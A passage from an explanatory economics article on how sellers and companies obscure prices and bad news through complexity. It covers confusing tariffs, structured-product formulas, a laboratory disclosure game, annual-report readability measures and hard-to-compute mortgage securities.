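The parts had no meaning and the objects never varied, so only the difficulty of the addition can explain the gap. Sellers who charged higher prices tended to make them more complicated, as Carlin's model predicts. After every round, buyers saw both totals and what they would have earned with the other seller, but their error rate did not fall. With 16 parts, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points a round. Sellers may have been learning as fast as buyers.

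A second experiment compared two sellers with four. Complexity raised the price paid by 69 percent with two sellers and by 38 percent with four. The extra sellers helped buyers in this experiment, even though buyers made the wrong choice 20.1 percent of the time with four sellers and 9.9 percent with two. *Does product complexity matter for competition in experimental retail markets?* (2011) found no significant effect of complexity on prices, but it varied the complexity of the product as well as of its price.

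### Confusopoly

In the 1990s Scott Adams, who drew the *Dilbert* cartoons, used the word "confusopoly" for a group of companies that sell similar products and confuse their customers on purpose to avoid competing on price, much like the sellers in Carlin's markets. His examples included telephone companies, insurers and banks. Economists have since tested the idea on mobile and energy tariffs.

Eugenio Miravete studied the early American mobile phone industry in *Competition and the Use of Foggy Pricing* (2013). He calls a tariff foggy if it can profit only from customers' mistakes, for example because another plan from the same company is cheaper however much the customer calls. Local markets began with one operator, and the entry of a second generally led to more foggy pricing. This fits the prediction that firms obfuscate only when they have rivals.

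Electricity is an even cleaner case, because every supplier sells the same product. In *Do Consumers Switch to the Best Supplier?* (2010), Chris Wilson and Catherine Waddams Price studied British households that had changed supplier purely to save money. Together these households gained less than half of what they could have saved, and at least 17 percent moved to a supplier that charged them more. High search costs can explain why somebody settles for a modest saving, but they don't easily explain a move to a more expensive supplier, which looks more like a calculation error. The study doesn't show that suppliers designed their tariffs to cause such errors.

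More capable customers may not make prices simpler. In a model by the economist Ioana Chioveanu, better-informed consumers are better off, but the market remains as complex as before. She names energy retail among the markets where complex prices are common.

### An 8 percent headline rate

Banks in Europe have sold households trillions of euros' worth of retail structured products, investments that pay out according to a fixed formula linked to something like a share index. A typical example is Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010. For each €1,000 invested, it pays €1,120 after 18 months if the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies, is at or above its starting level. Otherwise it runs for three years, then pays €1,240 if the index is at or above its starting level, or €1,000 if the index is lower but at least 60 percent of that level. Below 60 percent,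 the investor loses the same percentage as the index, so if the index is at 55 percent, the investor gets €550.

Fixeo's headline rate of 8 percent a year is easy to grasp, but Fixeo pays it only in the best case. To work out what Fixeo is worth, a buyer would need to estimate how likely each outcome is, which professionals do with option-pricing software. The formula is fully disclosed, but very few households can calculate the value from it.

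Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, ran a text analysis of the formulas of 55,000 such products issued from 2002 to 2010. They found that products with higher headline rates had more complex formulas and more risk, and appeared to earn the banks more. An earlier version, *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016), measures complexity mainly by the number of features in the formula, such as early repayment or a cap on gains. Fixeo has three features, and the average product has 2.5. The average headline rate was 8.2 percent a year, while the benchmark five-year interest rate averaged 3.7 percent. Each extra feature was associated with a headline rate about 0.29 percentage points higher.

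To estimate what the banks earned, Célérier and Vallée priced 141 products linked to the Euro Stoxx 50 and compared the results with what customers paid. The hidden markup averaged 0.76 percent a year and rose by 0.34 percentage points with each extra feature. The disclosed entry and management fees showed no relationship with complexity, so the extra profit lay entirely in the formula. A 2007 European directive required distributors to disclose those fees, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that it may have encouraged banks to move their profit into the product's structure, where they didn't have to disclose it.

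Buyers earned less on more complicated products. Among products that had matured, each extra feature was associated with an annual return about half a percentage point lower (the paper's table gives 0.40, its text 0.58). The average return was 2 percent a year, 1.7 points below the return on a risk-free investment. The markup sample is small and covers one index, and all of these are correlations.

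Célérier and Vallée (2017) see complexity as a by-product of competing for savers who want a high yield, and not necessarily as an attempt to confuse them. In this respect the formulas resemble the insurer's renewal letters. Low interest rates make savers keener on a high headline rate, and a bank can offer one only by attaching conditions or risks, each of which lengthens the formula. The timing supports this account. When the benchmark rate fell by one point, the gap between it and the headline rate widened by 0.64 points, and formulas grew more complex.

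### Complicated prices for customers who differ

Prices can also be complicated for good reasons. Power costs less at night, so a tariff with separate day and night rates benefits both a household that charges an electric car overnight and its supplier. Somebody who rarely uses a phone shouldn't have to pay the same flat fee as somebody who is on it all day. A long list of tariffs may simply reflect customers' different needs.

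Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, responded to confusing bills by limiting each supplier to four tariffs per fuel from the end of 2013. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the limit had weakened competition and held back new kinds of tariff, and recommended removing it. Fewer tariffs were easier to compare, but suppliers had less room to offer something better.

Structured products have a similar defence. They let households buy a mixture of risk and protection that they could not easily put together themselves, and some features, such as a guarantee that investors will get their money back, do reduce risk. Célérier and Vallée considered this explanation and found that it required implausible assumptions. Many features have no clear effect on a product's risk. Savings banks, whose customers are mostly rural and on low to middle incomes, sold more complex products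 than commercial banks, so those customers would need the most intricate preferences. Households would also have had to become more willing to take risks than investment banks during the financial crisis, when the share of products on which investors could lose everything went up.

Célérier has since given the defence some support. In Faculti's *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (2024), an online research interview, she presents evidence that products with such formulas can encourage households to take more investment risk. That can be good for people who otherwise keep all their savings in cash, but it doesn't settle whether they pay a fair price for the products.

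No taste for risk can justify buying a product when another available product pays at least as much in every outcome and more in some. Vokata (2022) applied this test to 28,000 American structured products that offer a high yield in return for taking on losses. Many failed when compared with options that anyone could trade on an exchange. Their built-in fees averaged 5 to 7 percent a year across the whole sample, and the average return was negative.

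## A laboratory game in which senders must tell the truth but may complicate it

A bank can defend a complicated formula by saying that its customers want one, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is the real reason. A laboratory experiment can remove the honest reasons for complexity. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) does this with a game based on simple addition.

In the experiment, 294 people aged 25 or under played 30 rounds of a game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired the players at random, made one the sender and the other the receiver, and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. Senders couldn't misstate the number, but they could choose how many figures to split it into, from one to 20. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A secret number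 of 3 might reach the receiver as "3", or as 7, −9, 4, −2 and 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. If the time ran out, the computer guessed at random.

A receiver earned 110 units for a correct guess, 102 for missing by one and 57 for missing by four, and lost 54 for missing by nine. The sender's earnings depended only on the guess, rising from −54 units for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10, so senders wanted high guesses whatever the secret number was. Players could exchange 150 units for a dollar. Everyone saw the payoff table and knew how the computer produced the figures. After each round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

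By the same reasoning as in the honey market, every sender with a number above 1 should report it plainly, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a report is long.

| Secret number | Senders who used 15 or more figures | Senders who used five or fewer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

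Overall, senders used more than five figures 57 percent of the time. In reports with 20 figures, the secret number averaged 3.5, and receivers guessed 4.1 on average.

Senders with low numbers gained the most from padding. Those with a 2 earned about 18 units (12 cents) more than they would have if every receiver had known the number, a gain of 71 percent when payoffs are measured from the lowest possible one. Senders with a 5 gained less than 2 percent. Part of the gain came from the time limit. Receivers ran out of time on about a tenth of the 20-figure reports, so the computer guessed at random for them, and its guesses were too high on average. Excluding those rounds, receivers still overestimated the numbers in 20-figure reports by about half a point.

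When the same researchers studied senders who could stay silent, repeated feedback taught receivers to be suspicious. Feedback helped much less when senders padded their reports. Receivers' average error on reports of 15 or more figures fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders with a 1 lengthened their reports from an average of 14.5 figures to 16 as the game went on. Errors were about the same size in smaller sessions without feedback.

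### Skill, suspicion and overconfidence

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what the average secret number had been in reports of 16 to 20 figures. The players said 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and during the game they had guessed 4.2. Most knew that long reports hid low numbers, and even thought the numbers were lower than they were, but they hadn't guessed accordingly. Only 12.6 percent named an average above the true one, an answer the researchers count as naive.

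Players may also have lacked the skill to add correctly. At the end of some sessions, 160 players added up four sets of 20 figures and could earn $4 for a correct answer to one of them. A third got all four right. The researchers estimated from these answers that people add a report of this length correctly 72.5 percent of the time.

Receivers who add badly need not guess in the senders' favour if they know how often they make mistakes. Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. Only about 5 percent of the long reports in the experiment hid a 7. If she adds correctly 72.5 percent of the time, and is equally likely to get each of the other nine numbers when she doesn't, a sum of 7 is wrong about 45 percent of the time. When it is wrong, the true number is usually much lower, so her best guess under the game's payoffs is 6, whereas a receiver who is sure of her arithmetic guesses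 7.

About a third of the players who took the test overestimated how many sums they had got right. A player's guesses on long reports were about 0.24 higher for each sum the player wrongly claimed. To see whether this overconfidence could account for the errors, the researchers simulated several kinds of receiver, all of which added as badly as the real players.

| Simulated receivers | Average error on secret numbers 4 to 7 | Average error on secret numbers 8 to 10 |
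|---|---|---|
| Know their error rate and what long reports tend to hide | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| The same, but 12.6% are naive about long reports | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Overrate their arithmetic as much as the test suggests | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| Real players | +0.10 | −0.89 |

Overconfidence fits the receivers' mistakes far better than naivety or lack of skill, but the evidence for it is still indirect. Players' pay didn't depend on their answers about beliefs, and receivers who forget what long reports tend to hide would make much the same mistakes as receivers who are too confident in their sums. The researchers added this kind of forgetting to their simulation, but it didn't improve the fit. They also told 70 players how common each number was before asking them to add up more long lists. The errors on the lowest numbers were somewhat smaller than in the game, but the group was too small to show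 whether the difference was real. In their June 2018 draft, Jin, Luca and Martin attributed the mistakes to overconfidence alone, but in a later draft they attributed them partly to naivety.

### What length tells a reader

In this game, every figure in a report counts towards the answer, so the receiver has to calculate but not search. Most long documents do require searching, because most of what they contain doesn't matter to the reader.

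Suppose one clause of an insurance policy excludes flood damage, and a buyer has time to check five clauses, picked at random. She finds the exclusion 50 percent of the time if the policy has ten clauses, and 5 percent of the time if it has 100. In general, a reader who checks *k* of *n* items finds the one that matters with probability *k*/*n*, so the buyer would have to check 50 clauses of the longer policy to have an even chance.

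The arithmetic assumes that the buyer searches blindly. If she thinks to search the file for "flood", one check is enough. Length therefore hides facts best when the reader doesn't know to look for them.

A buyer who understands dilution can infer something from a policy's length. Suppose 20 of 100 insurers exclude flood damage, and all 20 write long policies. How strongly a long policy suggests the exclusion then depends on how many of the other 80 also write long ones, perhaps because their cover is complicated or their lawyers are cautious.

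| Insurers with flood cover who write long policies | Chance that a long policy excludes floods | The same chance after five checks that find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 80 | 71% | 70% |
| 40 of 80 | 33% | 32% |
| 80 of 80 | 20% | 19% |

Reading five clauses hardly changes the buyer's estimate, and she learns far more from knowing which other insurers write long policies. Suppose she refuses any policy that is more likely than not to exclude floods. If only eight honest insurers write long policies, she rejects them along with the 20 that are hiding something, so the honest ones have a strong reason to shorten their policies if they can. Once about 20 honest insurers write long policies, she accepts them all, and no insurer has a reason to shorten its policy. As with share prospectuses, the insurers with something to hide depend on honest ones writing long documents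 too.

An experiment by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen, which Jin and colleagues summarise, deliberately creates this kind of cover. A sender could make the receiver count red and blue balls to learn the answer, but the game followed the sender's choice only some of the time. An obscure message might therefore come from a sender who had wanted to be clear. In theory, that doubt is enough to stop unraveling completely, even if receivers are rational. Most senders did obfuscate, which was a sensible response to the rules.

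### Partly attentive investors and overloaded buyers

Other economists study readers who don't allow for what they have missed. *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2002) models a stock market in which some investors use everything a company discloses and others use only the most prominent figures. Two disclosures with the same content can then lead to different share prices.

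Suppose a company earns $10 a share before deducting the $2 a share that its employee stock options cost. Investors value the shares at ten times earnings. If the company deducts the $2 in its income statement, everyone sees earnings of $8 and the shares trade at $80. If it reports the cost only in a footnote, attentive investors still think the shares are worth $80, but inattentive investors think they are worth $100. If the two groups have equal weight in the market, the price settles at $90. The attentive investors could profit by selling more shares, but betting against the rest of the market is risky, so they stop before the price falls to $80.

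People can also be inattentive to silence. In Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience*, observers divide their attention between what senders disclose and what a failure to disclose implies. Senders withhold some information, and observers end up too optimistic. Requiring more disclosure can make observers' beliefs less accurate, because each additional disclosure competes for the same attention.

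Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, asks whether competition or regulation would help such readers. Competing firms can overload buyers without any firm intending to. For example, five lenders each send a borrower four facts about their loans, and she reads five of the 20. A lender that sends eight facts raises its share of her reading from a fifth to a third. If all the lenders do the same, each one's share returns to a fifth, but she now reads five facts out of 40, which halves her chance of seeing any particular one.

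A disclosure rule can give even a firm without competitors a reason to cause information overload. If the law requires a bank to state a fee that it would rather hide, the bank can comply but surround the fee with other facts. Persson concludes that rules may need to specify the format of a disclosure as well as its content. Even that may fail, because the firm can make the product more complicated instead. Regulators might then have to intervene in the product's design.

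### When good senders also prefer an unclear document

In the insurance example, honest senders send long messages because they have to. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, show that some honest senders may want to be hard to understand. Their model applies to anyone seeking approval from somebody who has to work to understand them, such as a bank asking a ratings agency to grade a security or a researcher submitting a paper to a journal.

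In this example, a journal referee dislikes accepting a bad paper as much as rejecting a good one. The referee reads each paper and forms an impression of its quality, which we can write as a score. Scores for good papers average +*d* and scores for bad papers average −*d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The better the referee understands the papers, the larger *d* is. A complicated paper takes more effort to understand, so the referee settles for a smaller *d*. The referee accepts a paper when its score makes it more likely to be good than bad. The table gives the results for a journal where 80 percent of submissions are good and one where 20 percent are.

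| Understanding (*d*) | 80% good: good papers accepted | 80% good: bad papers accepted | 20% good: good papers accepted | 20% good: bad papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.0% | 81.2% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.9% |

At the journal with few good submissions, the referee starts out inclined to reject, and good authors do better the more clearly they write. At the other journal, the referee starts out inclined to accept and rejects only after a bad impression. A referee who understands little knows that the impression is unreliable and accepts almost everything. A careful referee takes bad impressions more seriously and so rejects some good papers that make a bad impression by chance. Good authors therefore gain slightly from murkier writing if the subject is so difficult that even a plainly written paper gets the referee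 only to *d* = 1, but they would choose plain writing if it could get the referee to *d* = 2.

Perez-Richet and Prady assume that good authors set the style and bad authors copy it, because a paper that looked different would reveal a bad author. Their model therefore predicts that good and bad papers will be equally complicated, so a referee can't learn anything from the complexity. Complicating a paper also takes effort, so good authors do it only if the gain in approvals is worth it.

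Related models also show no simple link between obscurity and low quality. In *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2020), a designer chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product, and complexity isn't necessarily a sign of low quality. Malenko (2020) gives a simpler case. If buyers already think well enough of a product to accept it without examining it, the seller makes it as complex as possible because there is nothing to gain from letting them examine it.

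In these models, the sender's choice depends on how the reader is already inclined. In Bloedel and Segal (2019), *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, it depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. Learning takes the reader effort, and she stops when learning more isn't worth it. A sender who shares her goals, such as a doctor explaining a treatment, keeps messages simple so that she spends her attention on what matters. A sender whose goals conflict with hers uses detailed messages to exploit her inattention and lead her into mistakes. The reader's difficulty is that she sees the detail but may not know the sender's goals.

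### How the predictions compare with the experiments

Unraveling predicts that only senders with the worst news will complicate their reports, while Perez-Richet and Prady predict that good and bad senders will write equally complicated ones. The senders at Harvard fell between the two. They padded their reports most often when their numbers were lowest and steadily less often as the numbers rose, but 39 percent of those with a 5 used at least 15 figures. The game isn't a fair test of the journal model, though. A one-figure report reveals the secret number exactly, so a sender with a 1 can't pass for a sender with a 10 by being brief. In the journal model, a bad author can write as plainly as a good one and still hope that the referee makes a mistake.

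The theories also differ on whether readers are wrong on average. A rationally inattentive reader allows for what she misses, so she isn't systematically too optimistic, whereas the observers in Hirshleifer and colleagues' model are. The Harvard receivers were also too optimistic about long reports, despite 30 rounds of practice on both sides of the game. Other laboratory results are more mixed. In an earlier experiment by Martin alone, sellers priced objects whose value buyers had to work out from a string of figures, and behaviour largely matched a model of rational inattention. Kenan Kalaycı and Jan Potters used similar objects and found that longer strings led to more mistakes and higher prices, but their buyers were under heavy time pressure and knew nothing about the sellers' incentives.

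Rational inattention also implies that people will skip reading that isn't worth the trouble. A receiver at Harvard who guessed 3 for every report of 15 or more figures, without adding up the figures, would have earned about 88 units a round on average from those reports. A correct guess paid 110, so adding could earn her at most 22 more units, or about 15 cents. Yet only 5 percent of receivers with a long report answered within 20 seconds, and those who worked through all 20 figures in time took 43 seconds on average. Answering quickly saved them little time, because they had to wait for the other players before the next round. A tenant with a lease or an investor with a prospectus can do something else with the time, so the game probably understates how often people skip long documents.

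On this evidence, readers who work through complicated information are likely to trust their own reading of it too much. Most models of limited attention leave out this overconfidence, but it affects which remedies will work. Teaching people that senders complicate bad news won't help much if they already believe it. Jin and colleagues propose a further experiment in which receivers could pay for a calculator that adds up the figures for them. They expect overconfident receivers to undervalue it, so some of the people who most need the help would turn it down.

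## Corporate annual reports: length, difficult prose and bad news

A small investor can be protected from bad news in an annual report without reading it. If a few careful investors find a bad fact and sell, the share price falls, and everyone who buys afterwards pays a fairer price. In *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* (2002), Bloomfield proposed that the harder a fact is to extract from public data, the less fully market prices reflect it, which would weaken this protection.

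Suppose a note on page 90 of a report implies that each share is worth 50 cents less than its price. An analyst would need $20,000 worth of time to work this out, and she could bet against 30,000 shares before her own trading moved the price. She would make only $15,000, so she doesn't do the analysis and the shares stay overpriced. The analysis is profitable only if the shares are overpriced by more than about 67 cents each. If the company made the note take twice as much work to analyze, it could hide bad news worth up to about $1.33 a share.

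The analyst in this example makes no mistake. Bloomfield based his hypothesis on models in which investors are rational and extracting facts takes effort, whereas Hirshleifer and Teoh explained the mispriced stock options by assuming that some investors overlook the footnote.

### Measuring how hard a report is to read

Nobody can observe the cost of extracting a fact from thousands of reports, so researchers estimate it from the text. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, used the number of words and the Fog index, a formula devised by Robert Gunning. The index estimates how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on first reading:

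Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A score of 12 to 14 counts as ideal, and a score of 18 or more as unreadable. For example, the sentence "The company's management expects revenue from its domestic operations to increase in February" has 13 words, six of which (46.2 percent) have at least three syllables, so it scores 0.4 × (13 + 46.2), or 23.7.

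Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004 on Form 10-K, the detailed annual report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires. After removing headings and tables, Li found an average score of 19.4, compared with 15.2 for editorials in the *Wall Street Journal*. Half of the reports were longer than 23,000 words.

Companies with lower earnings filed reports that were longer and harder to read, even after Li allowed for size, age, industry, mergers and how much the business fluctuated. Companies that lost money scored only 0.16 higher on Fog than profitable ones, the equivalent of adding two words to every fifth sentence. Li also calls the difference in length small, but it comes to about 20 percent, or roughly 4,700 extra words in a typical report.

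Because the financial tables already show a loss, a company gains more by using prose to obscure whether a good year will last. Li therefore also looked at whether profits lasted. A company three-quarters of the way up the Fog ranking carried about $5 less of every extra $100 of profit into the following year than a company a quarter of the way up. This made the Fog ranking about as informative as accruals, the profits a company books before the cash arrives, which investors already treat as a warning sign. Li found no matching pattern among companies with losses, although a company trying to hide bad news would also want a lasting loss to look temporary.

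The study's share price data did not support the incomplete revelation hypothesis. If difficult prose had kept bad news out of prices, the shares of companies with hard-to-read reports should have done worse as the news came out, but Li found no such link over the next four years. Li concluded that either investors seem to understand what a difficult report implies or the effect was too small to detect.

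In a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017), Scott Asay, Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp describe research in which investors who got less readable disclosures relied more on outside information. The researchers conclude that this at least partly defeats the purpose of obscure writing. They also warn that investors may trust a very readable report too much and neglect other sources.

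### Why the Fog index fails on financial text

Anyone who reads business news can understand the sentence about February, even though it scores as unreadable. "We sold a put on the bonds and booked the swap as a hedge" scores 5.6, below the range for children's writing, because it has only 14 words and no long ones. Few people without financial training could explain it.

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, reject the Fog index because ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management" dominate its count of long words in 10-Ks. Sentence length is a reasonable measure in principle, but it is hard to calculate for documents full of headings, lists and abbreviations.

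Loughran and McDonald recommend a cruder measure of readability, the size in bytes of the complete file a company submits to the SEC. After larger filings, share prices fluctuated more, analysts disagreed more about future earnings, and actual earnings differed more from what the market expected. They take this to mean that investors had more trouble getting the important facts out of longer documents. They advise the SEC to worry less about style and to encourage shorter reports, though they think a fixed page limit would be unreasonable.

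File size is also a flawed measure of how well a report communicates, because a complicated company needs a longer report. In 2014, Loughran and McDonald allowed for other company characteristics and thought that complexity didn't explain their result. They treated larger earnings surprises and more volatile share prices as signs that a report communicated badly. For *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2024), they built a list of words that indicate a complicated business and tested it partly by checking whether it predicted the same two outcomes. Both outcomes can therefore follow either a badly written report or a clear report on a company that is hard to forecast.

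### Hidden bad news or a complicated business

In *Discussion of Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (2008), Bloomfield weighed several explanations for Li's results. Managers may write obscurely to hide poor results, or bad news may take more explaining. For example, a retailer that closed 40 shops has to explain broken leases, redundancy payments, unsold stock and what it expects to happen next, while one that had a good year can write that sales rose in every region. Li's figures partly fit this second explanation, since reports were harder to read at companies with large unusual losses or volatile earnings.

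If good news is easier to write about, companies that narrowly improve on last year's profit should have reports that are easy to read. But some of these companies probably reached the target through earnings management, which means using the discretion that accounting rules allow to raise reported profit. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) examined the section where managers discuss the year's results in their own words. The companies most likely to have managed their earnings to beat the previous year's had more complex discussions, contrary to Li's overall pattern.

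This is better evidence of obfuscation than the difference between good years and bad ones, because the simple version of the rival explanation predicts the opposite. It is still limited, because Lo and colleagues could identify only the companies most likely to have managed their earnings, and they measured complexity with the Fog index. The transactions that produced the extra profit might also be hard to describe, even for a manager who wanted to be clear.

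Siano and Wysocki found that the proportion of numbers in the managers' discussion largely accounted for the link between readable reports and profits. A plausible explanation is that a sentence such as "Sales rose 6 percent to $212 million" is short and has no long words, so a company that reports its results in figures gets a low Fog score without trying to write clearly.

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate the two sources of complexity by studying the calls in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. Analysts also use technical language when the business requires it, but they have no reason to hide the company's bad news. Their language therefore gives a benchmark for how complicated the managers' language needs to be.

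Suppose managers typically score 13 when the analysts on the call score 11, and 16 when the analysts score 15. A chief executive who scores 16 when the analysts score 15 is using about as much technical language as the subject requires. If the analysts score only 11, a score of 16 is three points above the benchmark, and the method counts those three points as obfuscation.

The gap between what well-informed investors and other investors knew was smaller where the informative part was larger, and wider where the obscuring part was larger. Adding the two parts together, as most earlier studies had done, would have hidden these opposite effects. Arnold (2018), in a digest for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reports that obfuscation reduced liquidity by as much as 12 percent at median values. Liquidity is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its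 price.

Using the same method, Huang and Bushee (2019) found in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity on Conference Calls?* that earnings grew more slowly after calls with more of the obscuring part of complexity and faster after calls with more of the informative part. But "obfuscation" here means any complexity the benchmark leaves unexplained, so it includes complexity from managers who were nervous, spoke badly or had a cautious lawyer present, as well as from those trying to mislead.

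### Small changes that investors overlook

A company can also disclose bad news by changing a few words in a long document that it otherwise copies from the year before. The average 10-K was about six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from those two decades with the same companies' reports from a year earlier.

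One of their examples is Baxter International, a medical products company. In its 2008 report, Baxter warned that it might face additional charges over its Colleague infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids to patients. In the next report, filed on February 23, 2010, Baxter warned of "substantial" additional charges and "significant asset impairments", and mentioned recalls 50 percent more often. The share price didn't react. In late April the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on infusion pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. Baxter's shares fell by more than 20 percent in the two weeks around those articles.

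Cohen and colleagues looked for such changes in every company's reports by scoring the similarity of each pair of documents in four ways. One method divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words and score 0.83. If the second sentence is instead "We expect weakness in sales", the two share only two of eight words and score 0.25. The score measures how much a company's wording has changed, but not whether the news is good or bad.

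Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying the group with the smallest changes and betting against the group with the largest. The table shows the return after adjusting for standard measures of risk.

| Where the wording changed | Extra return per month |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, with companies counted equally | 0.18–0.45% |
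| Anywhere, with companies weighted by market value | 0.34–0.58% |
| Managers' discussion of results | 0.11–0.22% |
| Language about lawsuits | 0.71% |
| Risk factors | up to 1.88% |

The largest figure is more than 22 percent a year, but Cohen and colleagues call the results for individual sections suggestive because they varied with the method. The second row, at 4 to 7 percent a year, is a better guide to the size of the effect. About 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone, and the positive ones predicted higher returns. Changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies, so investors had missed real information.

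On average, prices did not move when companies filed the reports. They drifted down over the following six months and didn't recover, as the incomplete revelation hypothesis predicts. The SEC's download records are also consistent with the hypothesis. When more of the people who downloaded a report also downloaded the previous year's, prices responded more at the time of filing and the changes predicted later returns less strongly. The effect was also concentrated in reports that didn't explicitly compare the current year with the last one. The tables in a 10-K show earlier years' figures alongside the new ones, but a reader who wants to know what has changed in the text usually has to find last year's report and compare the two.

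The size of the return is harder to explain if investors are rational. Word processors can compare two documents, and an investor with $10 million in this strategy would have earned at least $34,000 a month before costs. Cohen and colleagues argue that trading costs don't explain why so few investors used the strategy, since the companies that changed their reports were on average larger than the others and cheaper to bet against. They attribute this to inattention, an explanation closer to Hirshleifer and Teoh's model than to Bloomfield's. Their data end in 2014, before investors could ask a language model to compare two reports.

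### What a filing can show about intent

Li looked for signs of motive. Executives who hold many unexercised stock options have more reason to delay bad news, because they lose money if the share price falls before they can use the options. The link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at companies whose executives held more of these options. Li also counted types of words that psychologists had linked to lying, with mixed results. Profits lasted less well at companies whose managers used more causal words such as "because" and more future-tense verbs. But managers at companies with low earnings referred to themselves more and used more words such as "except" and "without", although people who lie tend to do both less. Li cautions that the psychologists studied individuals, whereas a team of managers and lawyers writes an annual report.

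*Strategic complexity in disclosure* (2023) reports that narrative makes up roughly 80 percent of an annual report's content and that managers have considerable latitude over how complex to make it. Some use that latitude to give investors more detail, and others to make the information harder to use. Obscure wording could also survive without anyone ordering it, as with the insurer's renewal letters, if nobody asks for a clearer draft when the news is bad.

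Reports also grow long for reasons unrelated to hiding. New accounting and SEC requirements explain most of the growth in 10-Ks, and three topics (fair value, internal controls and risk factors) account for nearly all of the growth. Bloomfield (2012), in *A Pragmatic Approach to More Efficient Corporate Disclosure*, blames rules that push companies to include anything that might be relevant and do nothing to discourage material that adds little to what investors know. He adds that if companies disclosed only what was newsworthy, investors could take an omission to mean that nothing important had happened, but they can't draw that conclusion from a report that includes everything.

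Fear of lawsuits adds to the pressure, as it does with share prospectuses. Cohen and colleagues point out that most shareholder suits over disclosure concern bad news that a company left out, so a lawyer has a reason to add a warning but little reason to draw attention to it. Baxter's lawyers may have added a warning without drawing attention to it. The new wording was franker than the old and stated the risk plainly, but an investor who had read the 2008 report and skimmed the next one could easily have missed it.

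Efretuei and Hussainey, in *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, reviewed 126 articles and concluded that the main difficulty with the index is still separating a company's complexity from its efforts to obscure. Better measures reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. Researchers can show that a report is harder to read than the business seems to need, that executives stood to gain from this, and that investors missed what it disclosed. All three could be true of a company whose managers just wrote badly. To find out why a warning ended up on page 90, researchers would need the earlier drafts, the emails between managers and lawyers, or the testimony of the people who wrote it. They rarely get these, but courts can order companies to produce them.

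## Mortgage securities with hidden bad loans: facts too costly to compute

Anyone who compared Baxter's two annual reports line by line would have found the new warning. With some other disclosures, even a patient reader with a powerful computer cannot work out the hidden fact. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, illustrate this with multiplication. Multiplying 7019 by 5683 takes a minute with a pencil and gives 39,888,977. Working back from 39,888,977 to the two numbers takes far longer, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. A computer can still factor a number this small at once, but nobody knows how to factor a suitably chosen 1,000-digit number, short enough to print in a paragraph, in any plausible time on existing machines.

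They imagine a contract that contains a number like this and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's prime factors. Suppose the payment is $1 million and the number is the product of two large primes and ends in 7. The factors must then end in 1 and 7, or in 3 and 9. If forecasters see a 40 percent chance that unemployment will round to 3 percent, and almost no chance of 1, 7 or 9, the contract is worth about $400,000 if the factors end in 3 and 9, and almost nothing if they end in 1 and 7. The seller chose the factors and knows which case applies, but the buyer can't tell even after reading every term.

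A buyer who offers $200,000, the average of the two values, will attract only sellers with worthless contracts. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 for used cars, where buyers can't tell the bad ones ("lemons") from the good. A seller with a valuable contract can easily avoid the problem by printing the two factors. The buyer multiplies them to check, and treats any contract without factors as worthless, just as the beekeepers' customers treat a jar without a certificate. Arora and colleagues argue that a seller of mortgage securities can hide bad loans behind a similarly hard calculation, and that an honest seller has no equivalent proof to show buyers.

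### Concentrating the bad loans

Banks sell mortgages in bundles partly because bundling protects buyers who know less than the bank. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in a shorter article with the same title, use the example of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing. If 10 percent of borrowers default, the bundle pays $90 million on average, and if 15 percent default, it pays $85 million. The bank can sell a claim on the first $80 million and keep the rest, which takes the first losses. This kind of security is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. As long as borrowers default independently, the higher default rate lowers the claim's average payout by less than $0.2 million, so the buyer doesn't need to know much about the loans.

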